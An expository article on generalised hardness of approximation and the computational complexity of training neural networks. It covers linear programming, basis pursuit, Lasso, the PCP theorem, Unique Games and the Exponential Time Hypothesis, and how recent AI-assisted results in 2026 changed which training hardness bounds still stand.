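# Generalised hardness of approximation and the limits of training models to guaranteed accuracy

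## What would it mean to guarantee the accuracy of a trained model?

Generalised hardness of approximation is a limit on what algorithms can compute. For certain optimisation problems, a program can find the solution to, say, two correct digits, but no program can reliably find the third, however fast the hardware or long the run. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem*, proved this for several standard problems in statistics and data science. Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023), in *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization*, connected it to the training of a simple kind of neural network. Because training is a form of optimisation, this limit can also restrict what anyone can guarantee about a trained model. Whether it does depends on which of at least four meanings of "accurate" the guarantee uses.

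### Training as optimisation

Training starts from data: a list of inputs a₁, …, aₘ, each paired with the output y₁, …, yₘ that the model should produce. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters or weights. In the simplest case, a linear model, the weights form a vector x of length N, and the prediction for an input a is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by its weight. A loss function turns the mismatch between predictions and wanted outputs into a single number. The usual choice for this model is the squared loss,

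L(x) = ½‖Ax − y‖₂²,

where the rows of the matrix A are the inputs, the vector y holds the wanted outputs, and ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length.

Gradient descent reduces the loss by starting from some x, computing the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), taking a small step in the opposite direction, and repeating until the improvements become negligible. Each step uses only the local slope. That is enough to minimise the squared loss of a linear model, where every local minimum is also a global one, but a deep network's loss can have many local minima that are not global.

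Modern networks usually have far more parameters than training examples. In the linear model, if the number of parameters N is larger than the number of examples m and the inputs are linearly independent, Ax = y has infinitely many solutions, all with zero loss. Gradient descent ends up near one of them, and its bias towards particular solutions is called implicit regularisation.

### Four different promises

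A low training loss is the easiest guarantee to meet, and anyone can check it by running the model over its training data. It is also the least useful guarantee by itself because, as Wind and colleagues note, networks with more parameters than data points can typically fit any training set, including one with random labels, where there is no pattern to learn.

A second guarantee is that the objective value, the number being minimised, lies within some ε of the best achievable. The objective value is often the training loss, but even then a low loss is not the same as one near the best achievable. Suppose the data contain the same input twice, once with the desired output 0 and once with 1. The best any model can do is predict ½ both times, for a squared loss of 0.25. On other data, a loss of 0.25 might be far above the minimum. To give this guarantee, one needs to know, or at least bound,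 the minimum.

Closeness to a minimiser is a guarantee about the weights themselves. The computed weights x must satisfy ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, where the minimiser x* is a point at which the objective value is smallest. If a problem has several minimisers, Bastounis and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest one. They say an algorithm computes K correct digits if that distance is at most 10⁻ᴷ.

Most users want a model that behaves well on new inputs. Zhao's monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), separates the empirical risk, the average loss over the training sample, from the population risk, the average loss over fresh draws from the same source. A program can compute the empirical risk, but it can't compute the population risk directly because the distribution behind the data is unknown. A model can minimise the training objective perfectly and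 still predict badly, or be far from any minimiser and predict well. The population risk is also only an average, and Zhao points out that a network with small loss may still be badly calibrated or easy to fool.

Generalised hardness of approximation is mainly about closeness to a minimiser. That promise is stronger than the one about objective value, and a very small example shows by how much. Take a linear model with two weights and a single training example, whose input is (1, 0.999) and whose wanted output is 1. Among all non-negative weights that fit the example exactly, find those with the smallest sum:

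minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + 0.999x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The only minimiser is (1, 0), with an objective value of 1. The point (0, 1.001), rounded to three decimals, also fits the example, and its objective value is about 1.001, a tenth of a per cent above the minimum. But it is about 1.41 away from the minimiser, because it puts all the weight on the second feature instead of the first.

Tightening the tolerance doesn't help. If 0.999 is replaced by 0.999999, the gap in objective value shrinks to about a millionth, but the distance stays at about 1.41. Bastounis and colleagues use this family of problems to test commercial software, with the shortfall from 1 as an adjustable parameter δ. No tolerance on the objective value that is fixed in advance guarantees closeness to the minimiser for every δ. Closeness to a minimiser does, however, limit the error in the objective value. A point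 within ε of a minimiser in Euclidean distance has a sum of weights within √N·ε of the smallest, though it may slightly violate the constraint.

Both solutions have zero training loss, and they make nearly the same prediction for a new input whose two features are nearly equal, as they were in training. But for the input (1, 0), one predicts 1 and the other predicts 0. Someone who only wants predictions, and who expects future data to resemble past data, may reasonably be content with a good objective value, which is what a large part of optimisation theory aims for. In other uses the vector x is the answer, and even an excellent objective value doesn't make up for a wrong x. For example, x may hold the pixels of a medical image reconstructed from scanner measurements, or the coefficients a statistician uses to decide which variables matter.

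### Linear programming, basis pursuit and Lasso

Three optimisation problems carry most of the theory.

Linear programming minimises a weighted sum of unknowns under linear constraints:

minimise c₁x₁ + … + c_N x_N subject to Ax = y and x ≥ 0.

The numbers c₁, …, c_N are costs, and the constraints might be that a factory must meet its orders and cannot produce negative amounts. The two-weight example above is a linear program in which both costs equal 1.

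Basis pursuit looks for the solution of a linear system whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 norm:

minimise ‖x‖₁ = |x₁| + … + |x_N| subject to Ax = y.

When the measurements y are noisy, the constraint relaxes to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ δ, where δ now stands for the noise level. The ℓ1 norm is useful because its minimisers tend to be sparse, meaning that most of their entries are zero. In two dimensions, the points of equal ℓ1 norm form a diamond with its corners on the axes. As the diamond grows from the origin, it usually first touches the line of solutions at a corner, where one coordinate is zero. The two-weight example is also a basis pursuit problem. Allowing negative weights would not change its answer, since |x₁ + 0.999x₂| never exceeds |x₁| + |x₂|, so any exact fit has norm at least 1.

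Lasso drops the demand for a good fit and puts a price on the weights instead:

minimise ‖Ax − y‖₂² + λ‖x‖₁, with λ > 0.

A variant of Lasso minimises the misfit ‖Ax − y‖₂ while capping ‖x‖₁ at τ. The penalised form adds a penalty to the training loss, so a solution with a lower training loss can have a higher objective value. With one weight, one example (input 1, output 1) and λ = 0.1, the problem is to minimise (x − 1)² + 0.1|x|. Setting x = 1 gives a training loss of 0 and an objective value of 0.1. The minimiser, x = 0.95, has a training loss of 0.0025 and an objective value of 0.0975.

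All three problems are convex, so a search that moves downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. They are considered easy, which is partly why the results about them were surprising.

### What a computer can do, and how fast

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow. Unless stated otherwise, an algorithm must halt on every input and produce an output. The standard model of computation is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory.

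An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most some fixed power of n steps, where n is the size of the input. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that needs n³ steps finishes after a million steps, while an exponential-time algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 40,000 years on a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second. Doubling the machine's speed would let it handle an input only one unit larger in the same time.

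P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a machine can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives Sudoku as an everyday example, because it is slow to solve but quick to check. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. Tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, in that a fast algorithm for one would yield fast algorithms for all. Computer scientists call these problems NP-complete, and call a problem NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these.

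Whether P equals NP remains open, though most computer scientists believe that it does not. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discusses two related results that Anthropic and OpenAI both obtained with AI. One is a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The other is a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, which holds that certain logic puzzles take exponential time. Aaronson puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. Hardness results for training that assume only P ≠ NP therefore stand as before, while those that depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis have lost their support.

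Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method showed that linear programming with rational inputs is in P. The bound on the running time grows roughly as n^3.5·L², where n is the number of variables and L is the number of digits needed to write the problem down. In November 2026 OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning that its number of arithmetic operations does not depend on L. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes whether such an algorithm exists as one of the two big open problems in optimisation, and Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, also reports the solution.

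Neither result covers inputs that a program can read only approximately. A number such as √2 has infinitely many digits with no repeating pattern, so L is infinite. Ordinary software stores even 1/3 as a rounded binary fraction. Bastounis and colleagues therefore study inexact input, where an algorithm can obtain the data to any finite number of digits but never exactly.

Under Alan Turing's notion of computability, a real number is computable if a single algorithm can take any ε > 0 and return an approximation within ε. √2 is computable in this sense, although no machine can print all its digits. A problem is non-computable if no algorithm can approximate the answer this way for all its inputs. When the input is inexact, even problems that look simple can be non-computable. Suppose a program reads the digits of a number r, which is either positive or zero, and must output 1 if r is positive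 and 0 if r is zero. If it stops after reading a million zeros and prints 0, it is wrong for some positive r whose first non-zero digit comes later. If it prints 1, it is wrong for r = 0. The same problem arises however many zeros it reads before stopping, and if it never stops reading, it never answers.

### What a worst-case result rules out

NP-hardness and non-computability are both worst-case notions: for every algorithm, there is some input in a stated class on which it fails. That input may differ from one algorithm to the next, so there may be no single input on which all algorithms fail. For example, if the answer to one fixed problem is (1, 0), a one-line program that prints (1, 0) solves it.

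A worst-case theorem is poor evidence about any particular training run. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that a classical theorem on the hardness of training even a tiny network does not make every practical instance hard, though it does show that the existence of good weights is no general reason to expect an efficient method of finding them. Computational Complexity allows that P ≠ NP could hold even if neural networks work perfectly well on the problems people care about. Huiberts gives an extreme case. A new theorem rules out a polynomial-time guarantee for the textbook simplex method, a popular way of solving linear programs, but the smallest bad example that Huiberts mentions has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real implementations don't follow the textbook. Bad inputs can also be common, and a worst-case theorem alone doesn't establish how often they occur.

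A guarantee, however, is also a worst-case claim. If a theorem shows that no algorithm can achieve three correct digits on every data set of a certain kind, then a guarantee of three correct digits for all such data sets is false, even after years of good results on typical data. The guarantee must be weakened or restricted to a narrower class of data.

Two kinds of barrier can prevent such a guarantee. In the first, an algorithm can find the answer to the required accuracy, but its running time becomes impractical as the problem gets larger. Barriers of this kind usually rest on the assumption that P differs from NP, and Wind and colleagues observe that many of them could disappear if the two turned out to be equal. In the second, no algorithm can get below a certain error on all the inputs, even with unlimited time and memory, and this remains true whether or not P equals NP.

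## What is hardness of approximation, and what does it assume?

For some optimisation problems, finding a rough solution is easy but finding a slightly better one is intractable. Hardness of approximation means that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a certain factor of the best, usually assuming that P differs from NP. The factor applies to the objective value, so these results don't directly limit how close an algorithm can get to a minimiser. The inputs are whole numbers, graphs or logical formulas, which a program can read exactly and in full.

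### Approximation algorithms and the threshold

An approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and has a proven guarantee on the quality of its output, even for the worst-case input. If OPT is the best achievable value, an algorithm with ratio α for a maximisation problem always achieves at least α·OPT, and an algorithm with factor r for a minimisation problem always achieves at most r·OPT.

Vertex cover is a simple example. The problem is to choose as few points in a graph as possible so that every link has at least one chosen end. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, but a short procedure gets within a factor of 2. It picks any link with neither end chosen, chooses both ends, and repeats until no such link remains. The links it picks share no points, and every cover must contain at least one end of each, so the procedure chooses at most twice as many points as necessary.

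A problem's approximation threshold is the ratio that polynomial-time algorithms can reach or get arbitrarily close to, and beyond which any guarantee is NP-hard. The threshold varies between problems. In the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable selection of items under a weight limit, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, but polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee any fixed percentage of it below 100, such as 99.9. Other problems have thresholds well below 1. The standard example is MAX-3SAT, which has a threshold of 7/8.

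### Seven eighths by flipping coins

A 3SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each join three of them with "or", such as

x or y or not z.

The clause "x or y or not z" fails only if x and y are false and z is true, which is one of the eight possible settings of its variables. The 3SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true, and it is NP-complete. The optimisation version, MAX-3SAT, is to make as many clauses true as possible. Every clause here contains exactly three different variables.

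If a coin flip sets each variable, each clause is true with probability 7/8. Expected values add even when clauses share variables, so a formula with m clauses has 7m/8 true clauses on average. No assignment can make more than m clauses true, so this average is at least 7/8 of the optimum.

A program can also get this result without relying on chance. It goes through the variables one at a time and works out the expected number of true clauses if the variable is true and if it is false, assuming coin flips set the remaining variables. It keeps the value with the higher expectation. The expectation never falls below 7m/8, and once every variable is set, it equals the number of true clauses.

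For some formulas, 7/8 is also the best possible. For example, if a formula consists of all eight clauses that can be made from three variables by adding or omitting "not", every assignment makes exactly seven of them true. Other formulas have an assignment that makes all their clauses true. An algorithm with a better guarantee than 7/8 would have to distinguish these two kinds of formula, which is the difficult part.

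### The PCP theorem

The NP-completeness of 3SAT does not by itself show that approximation is hard. An unsatisfiable formula with a million clauses may have an assignment that satisfies all but one of them. An algorithm that guarantees 99 per cent of the optimum could then satisfy the same number of clauses in this formula as in a satisfiable one. A proof of hardness requires a wide gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas in the fraction of clauses that can be satisfied, and the PCP theorem of 1992 provides this gap.

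An ordinary proof can contain one false line among thousands of correct ones, so someone who reads ten random lines will probably miss it. According to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proofs for any problem in NP can be written in a form that makes such spot checks reliable. A checking program uses a few coin flips to choose q bits of the proof and reads only those, where q is the same however long the proof is. If the statement is true, some proof always passes. If it is false, every supposed proof fails with probability at least one half, so twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting it to at most about one in a million.

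The original proof is notoriously difficult, and Irit Dinur later found a simpler one. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he gave up on fully understanding the original.

### A gap reduction, step by step

A gap reduction turns an instance of an NP-complete problem into an optimisation problem whose best value is high if the answer to the instance is "yes" and clearly lower if it is "no". Researchers also use gap reductions to prove hardness results for fitting neural networks.

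For a 3SAT formula F of size n, the program that checks a proof of "F is satisfiable" flips a number of coins proportional to log n. Each sequence of coin flips selects q bits of the proof and a test on those bits. The number of possible sequences is only polynomial in n, so one can list all the tests.

Each bit of the proof then becomes a true-or-false variable, and each test becomes a set of clauses. If q is 10, the bits that a test reads have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and the test rejects some of them. One clause of ten variables excludes one rejected combination, and eight clauses of three variables, with some helper variables, can replace each long clause. Each test therefore becomes at most 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 short clauses. The clauses from all the tests form a new formula F′.

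If F is satisfiable, some proof passes every test, and the corresponding assignment makes every clause of F′ true. If F is unsatisfiable, every proof fails at least half of the tests, and each failed test leaves at least one clause false. Every assignment therefore makes at least 1/16,384 of the clauses of F′ false.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm for MAX-3SAT had a ratio better than 1 − 1/16,384. We could run it on F′ and count the true clauses in its answer. F is satisfiable exactly when the fraction of true clauses exceeds 1 − 1/16,384. This would solve 3SAT in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

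A gap of one in 16,384 is far from 7/8. Johan Håstad closed that distance in 1997 with a checking program that reads only three bits and tests whether their sum is odd or even. Each test is an equation such as x + y + z = 1, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. Håstad proved that for any small ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations from systems in which no assignment satisfies more than ½ + ε.

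Each such equation can be written as four clauses, each ruling out one of the four combinations of values that violate it. An assignment that violates the equation therefore makes exactly one of the four clauses false. In the bad case at least about half the equations fail, so at least about ½ × ¼ = 1/8 of the clauses are false. In the good case almost all the clauses are true. Any guarantee better than 7/8 would separate the two cases if ε is small enough. Håstad showed by a further argument that the same holds when the formulas in the good case are perfectly satisfiable.

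A small change in the equations can make the problem much harder. If some assignment satisfies all of them, the elimination method from school algebra finds one quickly. If the best assignment satisfies only 99.9 per cent, setting the variables by coin flips still satisfies 50 per cent on average, but a fast algorithm that guaranteed even 51 per cent would prove P = NP.

### P versus NP

The 7/8 threshold depends on a single assumption, that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, a program could quickly check whether some assignment makes at least k clauses true, and could find the exact maximum by trying different values of k. All thresholds of this kind would then disappear, but many of those in generalised hardness of approximation would remain.

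The P versus NP question was still open in November 2026. OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on 6 October, but Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none brought the question closer to a solution. On 4 November, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he wrote that AI had still not solved it and that he expected it to need techniques AI would not come up with on its own.

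In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, published reasons for believing P ≠ NP that he had drafted about two years earlier. One is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed, but he gives more weight to the fact that one such algorithm would lead to fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He had no comparable theorem for three narrower assumptions that he also believed, and all three were disproved in October 2026. One of them was that no algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, could improve on the exponent 2 in the running time n². Anthropic found an algorithm with exponent 1.9992.

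These failures weaken the argument from long and fruitless search, because that argument had also supported the assumptions that failed. They do not affect the argument from NP-completeness.

### Unique Games

For many problems, the PCP theorem and its refinements left a gap between the best algorithm and the best hardness result. For vertex cover, a simple algorithm guarantees a factor of 2, but NP-hardness has been proved only for factors below about 1.41, so the best achievable factor could lie anywhere in between. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would settle many such cases.

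*Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) defines a unique game as a graph in which every point must receive one of R labels and each link has a rule that pairs the labels at its two ends one-to-one. The aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible. If some labelling satisfies them all, it is easy to find one by choosing a label for one point, following the rules from neighbour to neighbour, and starting again with another label if a contradiction appears. A connected graph needs at most R attempts. If a small fraction of the rules must fail, this method can go wrong at the first bad link. Khot conjectured that, for any small ε and δ and enough labels, it is NP-hard to tell games in which some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from games in which none satisfies more than a fraction δ.

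OpenAI's October release included a proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, identifies the proof's main new technique as a way of encoding labels in a much larger space with random noise. The noise rarely changes the label that an honest encoding yields.

Results that showed an approximation to be NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture holds therefore no longer depend on the conjecture, and ruling out an efficient algorithm now requires only the assumption that P ≠ NP. For vertex cover, any factor below 2 is now NP-hard, so the short procedure above is essentially the best possible. Max-Cut is the problem of splitting the points of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the optimum, and any better guarantee is now NP-hard. The widest consequence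 is for constraint satisfaction problems, a family that includes MAX-3SAT and Max-Cut. A 2008 theorem by Prasad Raghavendra now implies that one general method, based on a convex relaxation called semidefinite programming, gives essentially the best ratio for all of them unless P equals NP.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP rules out polynomial running times, but would still allow an algorithm for 3SAT that takes n^(log n) steps, far fewer than 2ⁿ. Researchers who wanted to say how long a hard problem must take needed a stronger assumption. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, in 1999:

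there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time.

This is the statement that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, appeared on 26 October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

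The factor log log n / √log n tends to zero, so for every ε > 0 the algorithm takes less than 2^(εn) time when n is large enough. The result also covers clauses of any fixed length, and it refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, because that hypothesis implies ETH. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

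The factor shrinks extremely slowly. For a million variables it is still about 0.97, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant hidden in the O. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. Majdoddin (2026) improved it in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, but still estimated that general 3SAT formulas would need about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, more than any computer will ever hold, before its proven bound beat existing methods.

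The refutation matters for theory because many lower bounds with a specific exponent relied on ETH or its strong form. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists several. One was that finding the largest clique, or group of mutually linked points, in a graph with n points takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0. Another was that the time needed to find a clique of size k has an exponent that grows in proportion to k, so trying all groups of k points is essentially optimal. The strong form had also supported the claim that no algorithm computes the edit distance between two texts in substantially less than quadratic time. Fortnow used that example in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), where he called such assumptions quite strong but thought a disproof unlikely in the near future.

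A lower bound may still be true after its premise fails, so researchers have to re-examine each case. Some of the bounds have turned out to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that subexponential algorithms now exist for vertex cover and for independent set, the search for the largest group of points with no links between them. The 2^(Ω(n)) bound for finding the largest clique is therefore also false, because swapping links and missing links turns a clique into an independent set. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives a subexponential algorithm for turning a graph into separate cliques with at most k changes to its links, which required a new reduction.

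For other problems the refutation gives no speedup, because their translation into 3SAT is too large. If the chosen points must form a connected piece, a natural translation uses about n log n variables. The new running time then has an exponent of about n·√log n·log log n, which is larger than the exponent of n for an exhaustive search. According to Fortnow, the refutation does not speed up Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem either.

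The 7/8 threshold still stands. Majdoddin points out that exact MAX-3SAT is now solvable in subexponential time when the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables, but subexponential time can still be far longer than polynomial time. Only the approximation results that used ETH to rule out better ratios or longer running times are at risk.

Brunner and colleagues propose to rebuild them on an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves satisfiability with clauses of any length in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time for any ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because their exponent is smaller than n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The lower bound that a reduction transfers to another problem depends on how much the reduction enlarges the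 formula. If it turns a formula of length L into a problem of size N = L^b, the hypothesis rules out running times of 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) for that problem.

Dinur's version of the PCP theorem enlarges a formula only by a factor polylogarithmic in its size, so b is 1. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, distinguishing satisfiable formulas with m clauses from those in which a certain fixed fraction of the clauses must fail takes more than 2^(m^(1−ε)) time, for every ε > 0. A guarantee close enough to perfect would then take almost as long as an exhaustive search. The framework loses logarithmic factors in the exponent, so it cannot recover every bound that ETH gives. For a certain clique problem, ETH rules out running times of 2^(o(k log k)), but the new bound rules out only 2^(O(k^(1−ε))).

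## How hard is it to fit a neural network to exactly known data?

Finding the best weights for a neural network can be NP-hard even if the network is tiny and the program knows every number in the training data exactly. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved this in 1988 for a network with three nodes. Later theorems cover more modern networks, and some also rule out approximate solutions. Almost all of these theorems apply only to networks whose shape is fixed in advance, and a program can often avoid the difficulty if it may choose a larger network.

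### The three-node network

Blum and Rivest's network has n inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights and constants classifies every training example correctly.

A hidden node of this kind divides the input space in two with a flat boundary. Suppose the output node outputs 1 exactly when both hidden nodes do. Each example labelled 0 must then lie on the side where the hidden node outputs 0 for at least one of the two boundaries, and the combinatorial problem is to choose which boundary that should be for each example.

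Blum and Rivest started from set splitting, an NP-complete problem. In one version, the task is to divide people into two teams so that none of the trios on a given list is all on one team. For four people and the trios {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, the training data are:

- (0,0,0,0) with label 1
- (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1), one for each person, with label 0
- (1,1,1,0) and (0,1,1,1), one for each trio, with label 1

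If a network fits these data, let team 1 be the people whose examples the first hidden node rejects, and let team 2 be everyone else. Then no trio is entirely on team 1. The first node accepts the all-zero input, so its constant b is positive. If it rejected the individual examples of all three members of a trio, each of their weights would be at most −b. For the trio's own example, the node would then compute at most −3b + b = −2b and reject it, although the label is 1. The same argument applies to team 2 and the second node.

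Conversely, a valid division into teams gives a network that fits. In the first node, members of team 1 have weight −1, everyone else has weight 2, and b = ½. The second node is the same with the teams swapped. A fast training algorithm would therefore solve set splitting. Blum and Rivest added a few more examples to rule out other ways for the output node to combine the hidden nodes.

Blum and Rivest's theorem concerns a perfect fit and assumes only that P differs from NP. It doesn't automatically apply to other kinds of node. Some papers also credit Blum and Rivest with showing that ReLU networks are hard to train, but Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) could not see how to derive this from the theorem and gave separate proofs in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*.

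### Approximate training of ReLU networks

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of its inputs. Goel and colleagues study networks that add or subtract the outputs of k ReLUs and measure the average squared error over m examples with n inputs each.

Even a single ReLU is hard to train. If we knew which examples should have a positive w·x, we could find w by solving a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which is convex. Every other example would get the prediction 0 and contribute a fixed error. The hard part is choosing which examples should get the prediction 0.

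| Network and data | Accuracy | Algorithm | Lower bound | Premise of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU, any data | Within a factor of the least error | None given | NP-hard, even for a factor of (nm)^(1/polyloglog(nm)) | P ≠ NP |
| One ReLU, bounded | Within ε of the least error | 2^(O(1/ε²))·poly(n, m) | No 2^(o(1/ε²))·poly(n, m) | Densest-subgraph hypothesis, now false |
| One ReLU, perfect fit exists | Exact | Polynomial | None | None |
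| k ≥ 2 ReLUs, perfect fit exists | Exact | None given | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| k ≥ 2 ReLUs, bounded, perfect fit exists | Error at most ε | 2^(O((k³/ε)·log³(k/ε)))·poly(n, m) | No 2^(o(1/ε))·poly(n, m) | Gap-ETH, now false |

The factor in the first row eventually exceeds any constant, so getting within a fixed percentage of the minimum error is not achievable in general. A single ReLU is easy to train if a perfect fit exists. An example with a positive label y requires w·x = y, and an example with the label 0 requires w·x ≤ 0, so linear programming finds the weights. With two or more ReLUs, the problem is NP-hard even when a perfect fit is guaranteed to exist. Allowing the error to be some multiple of the minimum doesn't help, since the minimum is zero.

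An additive guarantee allows the average squared error to exceed the minimum by ε. Such a guarantee is meaningful only on a fixed scale, because multiplying all the labels and inputs by 1,000 multiplies the squared errors by a million. Goel and colleagues therefore limit each weight vector to length 1 and each label to the range from −k to k. For a fixed ε, training then takes polynomial time in n and m. However, the running time grows steeply as ε shrinks. For one ReLU, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the exponent in the running time by 100. If ε is very small compared with 1/√n, trying all weight vectors on a fine grid is faster.

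Goel and colleagues also proved that these exponents were essentially the best possible, but both proofs relied on assumptions that have since been refuted. The Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, or Gap-ETH, is the conjecture that no 2^(o(n))-time algorithm can distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which a certain fraction of the clauses must fail. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that decides satisfiability within that time and also counts the satisfying assignments.

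The other premise concerns the problem of finding the κ points in a graph with the most links among them. Goel and colleagues assumed that no subexponential algorithm can approximate this within any constant factor, even if each point has only a limited number of links. This premise fails too. The number of links in such a graph is at most proportional to the number of points, N, so a logical circuit of size proportional to N can count the chosen points and the links among them. A standard translation turns the circuit into a 3SAT formula whose number of variables is also proportional to N. The new 3SAT algorithms therefore solve the original problem exactly in subexponential time.

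Either running-time bound could still be true. For a perfect fit, the Satisfiability Hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues favour would probably restore a slightly weaker version of the bound. The new 3SAT algorithms are too impractical to speed up training. The NP-hardness results depend only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

### Weights with infinitely many digits

Solutions to an NP problem must be quick to check, so they need reasonably short descriptions. The best weights of a network may not have such a description. Daniel Bertschinger and colleagues showed that even rational training data can force optimal weights to be irrational roots of polynomials of arbitrarily high degree, so the weights can't be written exactly as fractions.

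The right complexity class for this situation is the existential theory of the reals, written ∃R. Its basic problem is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. A problem is ∃R-complete if it and this basic problem are reducible to each other. ∃R contains NP and is contained in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers generally believe that ∃R is larger than NP and smaller than PSPACE.

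Training leads to polynomial equations because weights in successive layers multiply each other. If an input x passes through two linear nodes with weights a and b, the output is abx, so fitting an example with input 1 and output 6 exactly requires ab = 6. A well-chosen set of examples can encode a system of such equations.

Mikkel Abrahamsen, Linda Kleist and Tillmann Miltzow proved that training is ∃R-complete if the connections can form any pattern, even when all nodes are linear. Bertschinger and colleagues proved the same for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. In both cases, the problem is to decide whether some real weights bring the loss to or below a given threshold, with no tolerance. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) summarises both results.

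The proof of ∃R-completeness needs no unproved assumption. If P ≠ NP, then no polynomial-time algorithm for training exists, because ∃R contains NP. The claim that training is harder than NP-complete problems needs the further assumption that ∃R ≠ NP.

That assumption still stands, but ∃R may be lower than its old upper limit, PSPACE, suggests. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on Lance Fortnow's website, includes an OpenAI manuscript on deciding whether sentences of the form "there are real numbers such that for all real numbers…" are true. The manuscript places this problem in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes within PSPACE that starts from problems of counting solutions. ∃R covers only sentences without the "for all" part, so the result applies to it too.

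### Few inputs, few neurons

Training might be easier if the network or the data are small in some respect. For a single ReLU with a constant added to its weighted sum, a program can try every way of dividing the examples between the positive side and the zero side, and solve the convex problem that remains in each case. A flat boundary can separate 100 points in at most 9,902 ways in two dimensions, and at most about 10²¹ ways in 20 dimensions. Raman Arora and colleagues extended this method to networks with one hidden layer and one output. It runs in polynomial time if the numbers of inputs and hidden neurons are both constant, but the exponent on the number of examples rises with both.

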